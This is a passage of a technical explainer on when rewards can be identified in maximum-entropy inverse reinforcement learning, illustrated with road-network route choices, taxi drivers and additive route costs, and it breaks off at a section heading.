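On a road network with fixed connections, each road leads to only one junction, so no averaging is needed and the two forms of shaping are the same. With γ = 1, the change to a link is the difference between the potentials at its two ends. Setting φ = 1 at junction A and 0 elsewhere in the five-link network from the previous section gives the change mentioned there, which adds 1 to the cost of O-A and subtracts 1 from the costs of A-D and A-B.

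The table shows the original link costs, this version, and the myopic version, in which each link's cost is minus the logarithm of its choice probability. The last column adds 1 to every link's cost.

| | Original cost | Shifted at A | Myopic | One more per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-A | 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 2 |
| O-B | 2 | 2 | 0.86 | 3 |
| A-B | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 2 |
| A-D | 3 | 2 | 1.31 | 4 |
| B-D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
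| Route O-A-D | 4 | 4 | 1.86 | 6 |
| Route O-B-D | 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 5 |
| Route O-A-B-D | 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 6 |
| Share of O-A-D | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Share of O-B-D | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 57.6% |
| Share of O-A-B-D | 42.2% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 21.2% |

The intermediate terms cancel along any route. Along O-A-B-D, shaping adds φ(O) − φ(A), then φ(A) − φ(B), then φ(B) − φ(D) to the reward. The total is φ(O) − φ(D), and every other route from O to D gains the same amount, so the shares don't change. In the myopic column, all three routes have a reward 2.14 higher than in the original, and the shares are the same.

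Theorem 1 assumes that γ is below 1, so it doesn't rule out a second solution for a trip without discounting. Fixing v at zero at the destination does, provided that the driver is certain to arrive eventually. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, gives the same condition for the route formula and also requires that no loop be so attractive that the sum over routes becomes infinite.

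How many numbers about the link costs can an observer learn? Suppose the network has V junctions, including the destination, and E links, each of which lies on some route to the destination. The driver makes no choice at the destination. At any other junction with k links leading out, her choices supply k − 1 independent numbers. Adding these up over V − 1 junctions gives

E − (V − 1) = E − V + 1

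The remaining V − 1 numbers are the potentials, which the observer can set freely once the destination's potential is fixed at zero. Here E = 5 and V = 4, so the choices determine 2 numbers and leave 3 undetermined.

E − V + 1 is also the number of independent loops in a connected network, ignoring the direction of the links. Each loop consists of two routes between the same places, whose costs can be compared. The small network has two loops. From A, going straight to D costs 1 more than going through B, and from O, going straight to B costs the same as going through A. When λ is known, those two facts are all an observer can learn about the five costs from her choices. The cost of B-D on its own could be anything, since a driver at B has no alternative. In a town with 3,000 junctions and 7,500 usable links, an observer could learn 4,501 such numbers, leaving 2,999 undetermined.

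Altitude is a potential in this sense. If a cyclist dislikes each metre of climbing as much as they enjoy each metre of descent, this preference can never affect their choice of route from home to work, because every route has the same net climb. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) generalises the analogy by treating the possible transitions of a decision process as a directed graph and potential shaping as a gradient on it, adjusted for discounting.

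The free potentials don't affect some forecasts. If the council closes A-D or adds a known cost to B-D, the first three columns of the table give the same forecast, because the added terms still cancel on the remaining routes. They also cancel if the driver starts at O but travels to B instead of D. So without discounting, logging trips to new destinations on the same roads doesn't reveal the potentials.

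The two sets of link costs give different forecasts for a new road because the observer has to get its cost from elsewhere. Suppose the council builds a direct road from O to D, and evidence from drivers in another town suggests its cost is 3. With the original link costs, the model gives the new road 30% of trips. With the myopic costs, under which the old routes have much lower costs, it gets only 5%. The same problem affects any forecast of whether the driver will travel at all. The observer can't tell from her route choices whether the commute costs her 3 or 30, which one would want to know when deciding whether working from home would make her better off.

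### Adding the same amount everywhere

Adding 1 to all four rewards does not change the taxi driver's choices. This is shaping with φ = 10 at both ranks, since 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. In any endless discounted problem, a constant potential of c/(1 − γ) adds c to every reward, so the overall level of the rewards is one of the n numbers that choices do not determine.

On a trip without discounting, a constant potential adds φ − φ = 0 to each link, so it cannot produce an extra charge per link. In the five-link network, no other potential can either. A charge per link shifts choices away from routes with more links, as on the commute. In the last column of the table, the route costs rise from 4, 3 and 3 to 6, 5 and 6, and the share of O-A-B-D falls by half, so an observer who sees the shares can rule this column out.

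The difference arises because the trip ends, and discounting wouldn't remove it. With γ below 1, shaping changes the total reward of a route with m links by φ(O) − γᵐφ(D). This change is the same for routes of different lengths only if φ(D) = 0, which is why Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states. A nonzero constant potential violates this requirement.

A fixed penalty per link no longer affects the choice between routes when they all have the same number of links. On a square street grid, for example, all routes between two points that never double back cross the same number of blocks. More generally, Tran and colleagues state that constant shifts in the reward are harmless only if trip length is fixed or the analyst otherwise controls for it.

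An observer can estimate the charge per link because it affects choices, but its meaning depends on how the mapmaker divided the roads into links. If a new edition of the map splits B-D into two links at a minor junction, a model with a fixed charge per link will predict less traffic there, although the road hasn't changed.

### The noise scale as a further unknown

The results so far assume that λ is known. If it isn't, the formula in Theorem 1 gives a valid reward for every combination of λ and v, so the number of unknowns usually rises from n to n + 1. It stays at n when the person, like the taxi driver, behaves as if indifferent between all plans, because changing λ then produces no reward that shaping couldn't already produce.

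Shaping moves reward between the steps of a plan, while changing λ scales all the reward differences between plans. On the five-link network, the shares imply that O-A-D has a reward exactly λ lower than the other two routes, which have equal rewards. An observer who doesn't know λ can tell that O-A-D is the worst route, but not by how much. Since scaling λ and the rewards together doesn't change any choices, one can for many purposes set λ to 1 and treat it as the unit of measurement.

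The unit matters once the problem includes an amount in fixed units, such as a toll in pounds. Suppose two drivers both have shares of 15.5%, 42.2% and 42.2%, but a unit of λ is worth £1 to one of them and £4 to the other. Before the toll, O-A-D costs the first driver £1 more than the alternatives and the second driver £4 more. A £1 toll on A-D then cuts the share of O-A-D to 6.3% for the first driver and 12.5% for the second. Logs from before the toll can't distinguish the two drivers unless some price varied while the phone was recording.

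Comparing different people, or one driver at two times, raises the same difficulty. If she splits her trips more evenly between the routes in December, she may have stopped minding the longer route, or she may be tired and paying less attention.

Ng and colleagues' result about multiplying rewards by a positive constant applies here only if λ changes too, because doubling every reward while λ stays fixed makes a driver behave more like a perfect optimiser.

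### Continuous choices and actions nobody takes

Theorem 1 assumes finite lists of states and actions. Real drivers also choose their speed and lane position, which vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to Borel spaces, a general class that includes both finite lists and continuous quantities. They assume that every trip has a fixed number of steps T and that rewards are bounded and undiscounted, but may differ from step to step.

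Cao and colleagues had already covered a fixed number of steps for finite lists. If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is larger because v can change too. This leaves one free number for each state at each step, except at the end of the trip, where they assume the values are known.

In the general version, adding h to the reward leaves the distribution of trips unchanged if and only if

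hₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(s′) | s, a] + mₜ(s, a)

for each step t. The ψ terms are potential shaping with a separate potential for each step, which must be zero after the last one. The extra term m can take any bounded values on combinations of state and action that have probability zero, and it must be zero with probability one on the trips that the person makes.

In the maximum-entropy model, even a road that the driver takes once in a million trips has a positive probability, so unlimited data would reveal how it compares with the alternatives. On a finite network, the only combinations with probability zero are those at junctions she can't reach, such as the roads on an island with no bridge. With continuous choices, any single speed, such as exactly 50 mph, also has probability zero, so changing its reward wouldn't affect her behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the combinations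 with probability zero are the same for every bounded reward, so an observer can work out, before knowing any rewards, which ones her behaviour won't reveal.

People sometimes refuse an available action. Suppose a driver never makes an illegal U-turn, however long the log. The formula then gives the U-turn a reward of λ ln 0, which is minus infinity, so no finite reward fits her behaviour. An analyst can remove the U-turn from the driver's list of actions, but then the log contains no information about how much she would dislike it. Tran and colleagues warn against interpreting a legal prohibition as a strong dislike, and they treat road connections as part of the environment, not the reward.

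Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also work out which weights remain ambiguous when the reward is a weighted sum of features. A change to the weights is undetectable exactly when the resulting change in reward has the form of h above. One can find these changes by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal soft value with respect to the weights. On a network with fixed connections, the Hessian equals the covariance of the routes' feature counts, divided by λ. If a combination of features has the same total on every route, its variance is zero and its weight can take any value.

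With a separate feature for each of the five links, the Hessian has rank 2, which matches the count above. For the cyclist, suppose the features are the metres climbed and the net gain in height. Choices can identify the weight on metres climbed, which usually differ between routes, but not the weight on net gain, which is the same on every route. The set of undetectable changes doesn't depend on the true weights, so an analyst can run this check with any guess at them, even before collecting data.

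The main result of the 2026 paper is that, for rewards linear in the features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of logged trips. But the paper uses the Hessian to weight the errors, so an error in an undetectable direction counts as zero. More trips will improve the estimate of how much the cyclist minds climbing, but they won't reduce the uncertainty in the weight on net height.

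## What further data or assumptions pin the reward down

An observer can shrink the feasible set by recording the choices of people with the same reward in a second setting, or by assuming something about the form of the reward. Logging more trips of the same kind doesn't shrink it.

### Two drivers with one reward

By Theorem 1, an observer who knew the soft value function would also know the reward. Suppose two people have the same reward but different discount factors, γ and γ̃, or face different transition probabilities, T and T̃. Writing their common reward in terms of each person's policy and soft values gives

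λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) = λ ln π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) ṽ(s′)

for every state and action. The observer knows both policies, so these are linear equations in the unknown values v and ṽ.

The taxi driver from the previous section has γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. At both the airport and the city centre, he stays or switches with equal probability, as he would if every reward were zero. A driver with the same reward but γ = 0 cares only about the immediate reward. He leaves the airport with probability 0.711 and stays in the centre with the same probability.

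Because he ignores the future, his log-odds are differences in reward. Since ln(0.711/0.289) = 0.9, choosing the centre has a reward 0.9 higher than choosing the airport, from either rank. The patient driver gets the same 0.9 and is still indifferent, so being in the centre next must cost him 0.9 in discounted future value. That means 0.9 × (v(airport) − v(centre)) = 0.9, or

v(airport) − v(centre) = 1

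Theorem 1 then gives all four rewards up to a constant. If the reward for switching from the centre to the airport is 0, the others are 0.9 for staying in the centre, 1 for staying at the airport, and 1.9 for switching from the airport to the centre. The all-zero reward is no longer feasible.

Cao and colleagues state when this works in general. They call a pair of decision processes value-distinguishing if the equation

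w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that one of the two people's choices would not reveal, so the condition means that only the addition of a constant escapes notice in both settings. Their Theorem 2 says that if the pair is value-distinguishing, either the two policies determine the shared reward up to a constant or no shared reward fits them.

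The definition is awkward to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, the matrices I − γT_a and I − γ̃T̃_a are placed side by side, and the resulting blocks are stacked on top of each other. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the two taxi drivers, n = 2 and the rank is 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

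If the two people differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. Subtracting every other action's transition matrix from that of one reference action and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank n − 1. This condition does not depend on the values of the discount factors, so in theory any difference between them is enough.

Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed the test. But real settings usually have more structure than random matrices, and some of that structure makes the test fail. Suppose the council closes a road and an observer compares a driver's logs from before and after. The remaining roads still lead to the same junctions, so any function w solves the equation above with w̃ = w, and the new log doesn't narrow down the potentials that the old one left free.

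Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of the person's actions and of everything else in the state, observing more people is never enough to pin the reward down. For example, a commuter may be miserable whenever it rains, but she can't stop the rain, so this part of her reward never affects what she does, whether she lives in a wet town or a dry one. Her dislike of cycling in the rain can still show up in her choices, because she could take the car.

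Comparing transition laws also requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action. If the reward subtracts the jam penalty of 5 at the tunnel's entrance, the repair raises the average reward for entering from −2.5 to −0.5, although the driver's tastes haven't changed. To apply Theorem 2, an analyst has to attach the penalty to the jammed state instead.

A driver who never errs reveals less in each setting, because each choice gives only an inequality. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with Amin and Singh's, which showed that watching someone who never errs in several well-chosen environments can reveal a state-only reward up to shift and scale. On the commute, a driver who pays a £3 toll but not a £5 one values a minute at between 30 and 50 pence. Trying £4 halves that range, and four more well-chosen tolls narrow it to about 0.6 pence. This requires an observer who can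 set the toll.

### Checking whether the reward is shared

All of this assumes that the two people have the same reward, which the data can partly test. With k actions in each state, the two policies supply 2n(k − 1) independent numbers, while a shared reward has only nk − 1, ignoring its additive constant. So if the rank condition holds, the policies must satisfy nk − 2n + 1 equations for a shared reward to exist.

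For the taxi drivers, there is one equation to check. Since the patient driver always chooses evenly between the two ranks, a single reward can fit both drivers' logs only if the impatient driver chooses the centre equally often from both ranks. If he chose it 71.1% of the time from the airport but 60% of the time from the centre, no reward would fit both logs. In a problem with 18 states and 5 actions, there would be 55 equations to check.

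Passing the check doesn't show that the reward is shared. Suppose the patient driver is indifferent to everything, while the impatient one lives near the centre and gets a reward of 0.9 for going or staying there. The logs are the same as in the example, so the method returns the same four rewards, which are wrong for both drivers. These rewards wrongly imply that the patient driver likes the centre and that a future advantage at the airport offsets this liking.

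The check can also miss a difference in noise scale. If the impatient driver has λ = 2, his log-odds of 0.9 correspond to a reward difference of 1.8, and the airport's soft value is 2 higher, not 1. The equation still holds, so the observer cannot detect the difference. The calculation also requires both discount factors, which an observer rarely knows for a real person.

Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person while the environment changes, which avoids assuming that different people share a reward. It seems more plausible to me that a commuter keeps the same reward for a few months than that two people share one, but the method needs her tastes and noise scale to stay fixed and her habits to have adjusted to the change. The paper's experiments use simulated experts who share a reward by construction, so they don't show how often real people do.

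### The last decision of a shift

One person can supply both policies if they make a known number of decisions. Suppose the patient taxi driver makes 20 decisions in a shift, has the same reward at each, and doesn't care where he finishes. With the four rewards inferred above, he would choose evenly for the first 19. At the last, he has no future to consider, so he would choose the centre with probability 0.711, like the impatient driver.

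In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) gave a condition for identifying a reward that doesn't change over time, when the current state and action fully determine the next state. They draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can come next. If every point can be reached from every other, policies over a long enough horizon determine the reward up to an additive constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle.

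An action that leaves the person in place creates a cycle of length 1, which is enough to make such a graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist trying to infer what a mouse wants from its path through a maze should give the mouse the option of staying where it is.

A square street grid fails the condition because every circuit contains an even number of blocks. If the junctions are coloured black and white like a chessboard, we can add 1 to the reward of every block that starts at a black junction and subtract 1 from every block that starts at a white one. Without discounting, this changes the total reward of all trips of the same length from the same start by the same amount, so the driver's choices stay the same at every step, however long the trips are.

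Cao and colleagues extend the result to random outcomes and to any known reward for the final state. The unknowns are the soft values at the last decision, one for each of the n states. Every sequence of actions gives one linear equation in these unknowns, whose coefficients are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. The problem has full action-rank if n of these lists of coefficients are linearly independent. If the person could be in any state at the last decision, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the problem has full action-rank.

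For example, suppose A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. If someone starts at A and makes seven decisions without discounting, the numbers of decisions made at A, B and C could be (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) or (4, 3, 0). These three lists are linearly independent, so seven decisions are enough.

The inferred reward depends heavily on what the observer assumes about the final state. Suppose the taxi driver has no preference between ranks during his shift, but finishing in the centre is worth 1 to him because he lives there. At the last decision the discounted bonus is 0.9, so he chooses the centre with probability 0.711. Before that he chooses evenly, since he can get to the centre at the end from either rank. This produces the same log as before. An observer who assumes that he doesn't mind where he finishes will wrongly attribute his preference for finishing in the centre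 to the rewards he receives during his shift.

The method doesn't help with an ordinary commute either. The trip ends when the driver arrives, not after a fixed number of links, so under the models described so far her choice at a junction doesn't depend on how many links she has already driven, and there is no change of policy to compare.

### Assumptions about the form of the reward

An observer with one log and no deadline has to assume something about the reward itself. A common assumption in machine learning is that it depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues used it in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell a person's recorded steps from those of a simulated policy. The classifier gives each step a score of the form

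g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

in the hope that g will converge to the reward and h to a potential. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score equals ln π(a|s) when λ = 1. The observer could have got that number by counting, so the adversarial training adds no information about the reward. Any gain comes from the state-only assumption, and Kang's account also needs deterministic transitions, a condition on how the states connect, and training that reaches the exact solution.

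Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for deterministic transitions. Call two states linked if some state has one action leading to each of them. A state-only reward that fits the policy is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of such links join all the states. Whether one fits at all is a separate question, since it requires a function v with

λ ln( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σ [T(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, b)] v(s′)

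for every state and every pair of actions. There are usually more equations here than unknowns, so the data can reject the assumption.

Choice data can fit a state-only reward even when the true reward is not state-only. The patient taxi driver's log-odds are all zero, so a state-only reward fits them if both ranks have the same soft value, which makes every reward equal. This solution is unique because the two ranks are linked. But if his true rewards are the four inferred earlier, it is wrong, and we couldn't detect the mistake from his log alone.

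Assuming a state-only reward is less useful on a road network than it looks. If the states are junctions, the reward can't assign different costs to roads leaving the same junction. Treating each link as a state solves this, because the cost of a road then becomes a state-only reward. But from any link the driver can continue only to the links that leave its far end. Chains of linked states therefore connect only roads that leave the same junction, and the potential at each junction remains free.

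Economists more often fix the reward of one action in every state. Kang gives a proof of the result, which he credits to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Let a* be an action whose reward is known to be zero in state s. Theorem 1 then becomes

v(s) = γ Σ T(s′|s, a*) v(s′) − λ ln π(a*|s)

Fixing the reward of one action in every state gives one linear equation per state for the value function v. With a discount factor γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. Once v is known, the reward of every other action can be calculated. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, the fixed action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

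Kang describes this as a normalisation rather than a restriction because, for any policy, some reward of this form fits it. But forecasts can depend on the value chosen for the fixed reward. Setting the reward for staying to zero makes all of the patient taxi driver's rewards zero, so the model predicts an even split at the last decision of the shift. The drivers in our example choose the centre 71.1% of the time at that decision.

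Likewise, on the five-link road network, an observer who measures the costs of O-B, A-B and B-D as 2, 1 and 1 can recover the other two costs, 1 for O-A and 3 for A-D. If the observer instead sets the three measured costs to zero, the result is 0 for O-A and 1 for A-D. Both sets of costs reproduce the driver's choices, but using the zeros lowers the forecast for the previous section's new direct road from 30% of trips to 2%. To recover the real costs this way, the observer must measure one link out of every junction except the destination, which means 2,999 measurements in the town with 3,000 junctions.

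Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features reduces the number of unknowns without requiring more data. Rolland and colleagues test this on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. They observe two versions of the firm that differ in how volatile productivity is. With 400 states, the test requires a matrix of rank 799, but the rank is only 552, as expected when the firm can't influence productivity. They then assume that the features are output, existing capital and new investment. If these are the right features, the assumption identifies the reward exactly, rather than only up to a constant, because no combination of the three is constant.

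When the reward may change over time, an observer can look for a feasible reward that switches as few times as possible, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm starts at the last decision and works backwards. It extends the current interval for as long as one constant reward can explain every policy in it, then starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. They also propose looking for a reward built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, which they approximate with an easier convex problem.

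Choosing the reward with the fewest switches is a reasonable way to break ties, but it isn't evidence about the person. For the taxi driver's shift, the algorithm would return a reward that stays the same all day, such as the one with values 0, 0.9, 1 and 1.9. It would not choose a reward that is zero until the last decision, when it favours the centre, because that reward needs one switch, even though most people would find it the more natural explanation. Several rewards can also tie for the fewest switches, in which case the algorithm picks one of them.

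### Streets that cost the same both ways

For roads, a more specific assumption is that driving along a street has the same reward in both directions. On a connected network of two-way streets, this rules out all potential shaping.

For a street between junctions i and j, shaping without discounting adds φ(i) − φ(j) to the reward for driving from i to j, and φ(j) − φ(i) to the reward for driving back. If the reward is the same in both directions before and after shaping, these two amounts must be equal, so φ(i) = φ(j). If this holds for every street, and the streets connect all the junctions, φ is constant and the shaping changes nothing. With γ below 1, the condition on each street becomes (1 + γ)(φ(i) − φ(j)) = 0, so φ must again be constant, and fixing it at zero at the destination makes it zero everywhere.

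We can also get the cost directly. Let π(i→j) be the probability that a driver at i takes the street to j. When we multiply the probabilities for the two directions, the soft values cancel:

π(i→j) π(j→i) = exp( [r(i→j) + r(j→i)] / λ )

If driving the street earns the same reward in both directions, that reward is (λ/2) ln[π(i→j) π(j→i)]. For example, if 30% of drivers at i turn towards j, 20% of drivers at j with the same destination turn towards i, and λ = 1, the reward is ½ ln 0.06, or about −1.41.

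Streets that touch the destination are an exception. Every route enters the destination exactly once and ends there, so adding the same amount to the costs of all these streets doesn't change the driver's choices. A log of trips to another destination, such as the driver's trips home from work, removes this ambiguity if the costs are the same on both trips and the two destinations aren't next to each other.

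The formula relies on people using the street in both directions on the way to the same destination, which is plausible for a side street between two parallel roads. But on a street that leads straight towards the destination, hardly anyone goes the other way, so the estimated cost depends on a few unusual trips that the model may describe badly.

The assumption that costs are equal in both directions may also be false, most obviously on a hill. Without it, the formula still gives the average cost of the two directions, but the observer can't tell how to divide it between them. Comparing outward and return trips can disprove the assumption but can't confirm it. If a person's shares of each route differ between the two trips, as they do for some people, the costs can't be the same both ways. If the shares match, the costs could still differ by a potential, such as the cyclist's taste for losing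 altitude, because a potential cancels when routes are compared in either direction.

### When a forecast doesn't need the true reward

Forecasting behaviour does not require fully identifying the reward. Economists have studied which counterfactual forecasts choice data can support, including Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, whose work Kim and colleagues cite. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for the maximum-entropy model. Suppose an observer has the policies of two people who share a reward but act in different environments, and wants to predict behaviour in a third. All the rewards consistent with both policies give the same forecast if and only if every change to the reward that leaves those policies unchanged would also leave the policy in the third environment unchanged. Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into another rank test, which the observer can run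 before collecting any data from the third environment.

Behaviour can sometimes be predicted in new environments even when the reward can't be identified. For example, a reward for sunshine that a driver receives whatever she does has no effect on her choices in any environment, so getting it wrong can't spoil a prediction. It would still be a mistake to use the inferred reward to decide whether she would be happier in a sunnier town. Rolland and colleagues simulated movement on a grid where the wind pushes the traveller in a random direction. The reward was never identifiable, but policies from four different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern. In the investment model, data from firms with productivity volatility of 0.02 and 0.04 correctly predicted behaviour at a volatility of 0.6.

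They also ask whether the policies for two discount factors in one environment can predict the policy for any other discount factor. This works if some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the others, meaning that it doesn't matter whether that action is taken before or after another. Staying put has this property. Without a commuting action the prediction can fail, as they show in an example with two actions.

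These conditions assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. With estimated policies, a problem can pass the rank test and still give useless answers. Suppose the second taxi driver has γ = 0.8 instead of 0. With the same reward, he chooses the centre 52.5% of the time from either rank. Solving the equations for two drivers like these gives

v(airport) − v(centre) = (his log-odds of choosing the centre) / (0.9 − γ̃)

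where γ̃ is his discount factor. Now suppose the observer overestimates both of his shares by one percentage point. With γ̃ = 0, the estimated difference in soft values is 1.05 instead of 1. With γ̃ = 0.8 it is 1.40, and with γ̃ = 0.89 it is about 5.

Cao and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly changes in the unknown soft values affect the policies. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the free constant. If the next smallest is close to zero, a large change in the soft values barely affects behaviour, so small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward.

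Errors in the transition probabilities can also mislead the rank test, since a little noise can raise the rank of a matrix that should fail. Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, and call the second-smallest singular value of the estimated test matrix σ. The true environments pass if

σ > ε √(2k) max(γ, γ̃)

where k is again the number of actions. Passing by this margin guarantees only that the reward is identifiable, not that an estimate from a finite log will be close to it.

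Recent statistical work mostly fixes a reward first and then studies how fast an estimate approaches it. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to choose one reward from the feasible set and bound the error in estimating it from one long log. They say explicitly that the rule selects a representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity. More data brings the estimate closer to that representative, which may not be the person's own reward. They also point to research on how much performance an arbitrary feasible reward can lose in a new environment, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied in 2024.

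Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how errors carry over when a reward estimated from people's choices in one environment is used to plan in another. If the estimated reward is treated as exact, any error left in solving the first environment's equations has a proportional effect on the values in the second. They propose solving both environments' equations together, which leaves only smaller, higher-order effects from that error. Errors from estimating the transitions in either environment remain, and the method needs data from the first environment that cover the situations a good policy would lead to in the second. They tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment, and the results agreed with the theory.

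Hao and colleagues first fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, which generalizes fixing the reward of one action. With unlimited data, their method and the obvious method give the same answer. If the fixed averages are wrong for the people observed, both methods can converge to the same wrong forecast.

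## What it means for route costs to be additive

In the examples so far, the cost of a route has been the sum of the fixed costs of its links. Transport researchers call such a cost additive. To extend the idea to any objective, let the path utility u(ζ) be a number assigned to the whole route ζ. The path utility is additive if we can give each link a reward so that the link rewards on every route ζ add up to u(ζ).

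Route planners usually rely on additivity. A planner that works backwards from the destination stores one number per junction, the lowest cost of reaching the destination from there. This number is enough only if the best way onward doesn't depend on how the driver reached the junction. The soft Bellman equation relies on the same assumption.

*Solving a Best Path Problem* (Scott and Bernstein, 1997) gives a small example in which additivity fails. Drivers in the example place almost no value on saving a little time but care much more about saving a lot. A driver can go from node 1 to node 2 by link A, which takes 2 units of time and has a toll of 1, or by link B, which takes 1 unit and has a toll of 5. Link C then leads from node 2 to node 3, with a time of 10 and a toll of 3. The cost of a route is its total time squared plus its tolls. For a trip to node 2, A costs 5 and B costs 6, so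 A is better. For a trip to node 3, A and C cost 148, while B and C cost 129, so B is better.

If costs were additive, C would add the same amount to both routes, and the lower-cost link to node 2 would also be the better start for a trip to node 3. Here the best route to node 3 doesn't begin with the best route to node 2, so the usual shortest-path algorithms can return the wrong answer.

### How costs fail to add up

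The mildest failures of additivity involve pairs of consecutive links. For example, a left turn across traffic adds a cost that can't be assigned to either road alone. Zimmermann and Frejinger handle this by using the current link as the state, instead of the current junction. The reward for the next link can then depend on the angle between the two links, and the route cost is a sum over turns.

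Link costs can also depend on the destination. A driver may dislike roads that point away from where she is going, so the same road bothers her on the way to the dentist but not on the way to work. For any one destination the costs still add up, and a log of trips to that destination will look additive. But an observer can use the trip home to fill gaps in what the trip to work reveals, as in the previous section, only if each road has the same cost on both trips.

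A more serious failure occurs when the driver cares about a function of a total, such as lateness. Ten extra minutes matter little if she still arrives before her meeting and a lot if she doesn't, so the cost of a slow road depends on how long the rest of the trip takes. Scott and Bernstein's squared time is also a function of a total. The time needed for a link can also depend on when the traveller reaches it, because of traffic or a timetable. *Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems* (2022) includes a shortest-path problem of this kind.

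Whether a route's risk is the sum of its links' risks depends on how risk is measured and whether the links' travel times are independent. *Additive consistency of risk measures* (2013) shows that when travel times are independent and the risk measure adds over independent quantities, finding the least risky route is an ordinary shortest-path problem, with each link's risk as its length. The mean plus a multiple of the variance is additive in this sense, but the mean plus the standard deviation is not. For example, two independent links with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a combined standard deviation of 5, not 7. Variances don't add either if the links' travel times are correlated, as when rain slows both at once.

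Finally, some costs depend on the whole route. A city may cap what a traveller pays in fares or tolls. A nervous cyclist may judge a route by its most dangerous stretch, so a second dangerous stretch hardly matters. A walker may want one stretch along the river and one through the park, but not two of either.

Researchers can still model traffic when route costs are not additive. *The Traffic Equilibrium Problem with Nonadditive Path Costs* describes several situations where additivity fails and gives conditions under which an equilibrium still exists and is unique. But a forecaster using such a model is given the costs, while an observer who has only the choices needs a way to tell whether the underlying costs are additive.

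### Swapping the second halves of two routes

Take two routes from O to D that cross at a junction. The first consists of p before the junction and q after it, and the second consists of p′ and then q′. Swapping their second halves produces two other routes, pq′ and p′q. Together, the new routes use exactly the same links as the old ones, the same number of times. If utilities are additive, then

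u(pq) + u(p′q′) = u(pq′) + u(p′q)

The maximum-entropy model turns this into a statement about behaviour. If the probability of a whole route is proportional to exp(u(ζ)/λ), the equation becomes

P(pq) P(p′q′) = P(pq′) P(p′q)

and dividing gives

P(pq) / P(pq′) = P(p′q) / P(p′q′)

The left side is the odds of continuing by q rather than q′ for someone who arrived by p, and the right side is the corresponding odds for someone who arrived by p′. So additivity implies that the onward choice at a junction doesn't depend on how the traveller got there. The observer can check this without knowing λ.

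Conversely, if every pair of crossing routes passes the test, the probability of the next link depends only on the current junction s and the destination, so it is an ordinary policy π(a|s). As before, the myopic reward λ ln π(a|s) reproduces that policy provided that the traveller is certain to arrive, so some additive reward fits the behaviour.

The test therefore checks drivers' behaviour more than their motives. A driver will also pass if she chooses by another rule that depends only on the junction in front of her, such as the Bayesian rule described earlier. Additive costs can then reproduce her choices under the maximum-entropy model, but they may not be her actual costs.

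A turn penalty fails the test at junctions. Suppose roads enter a junction from the west and the south and leave it to the east and the north, and left turns cost 1 extra. The routes from west to east and from south to north have no turns. After the swap, one route turns left, from west to north, and the other turns right, from south to east, so the swapped pair costs 1 more. A turn penalty passes if we compare only routes that share a whole link and swap what comes after it, because the turns onto and off the shared link stay the same. A fare cap still fails this version, because tolls paid before the shared link count toward the cap on toll roads after it.

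Some networks offer nothing to test. Suppose that trips cannot loop and that there are R routes from O to D. Their shares supply R − 1 independent numbers, of which additive costs account for E − V + 1, where E and V are the numbers of links and junctions as before. This leaves

R − 1 − (E − V + 1)

separate equations to check. The five-link network has three routes, so the count is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, and any three positive shares fit some additive costs. A cap or a deadline on that network would leave no trace in her route shares. In a grid of ten blocks by ten where people travel only north or east, there are 184,756 routes and E − V + 1 is 100, so additivity imposes 184,655 equations. No log will cover that many routes, but an observer can still check at busy junctions whether people who came from different directions continue in the same proportions.

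Real drivers rarely pass the same junction twice, and whether a route does so depends on the whole route. If swapping parts of two sensible routes produces one that doubles back on itself, its share will be close to zero and the test will fail for a reason that has little to do with cost. It makes sense to exclude such pairs from the test.

### A toll with a cap

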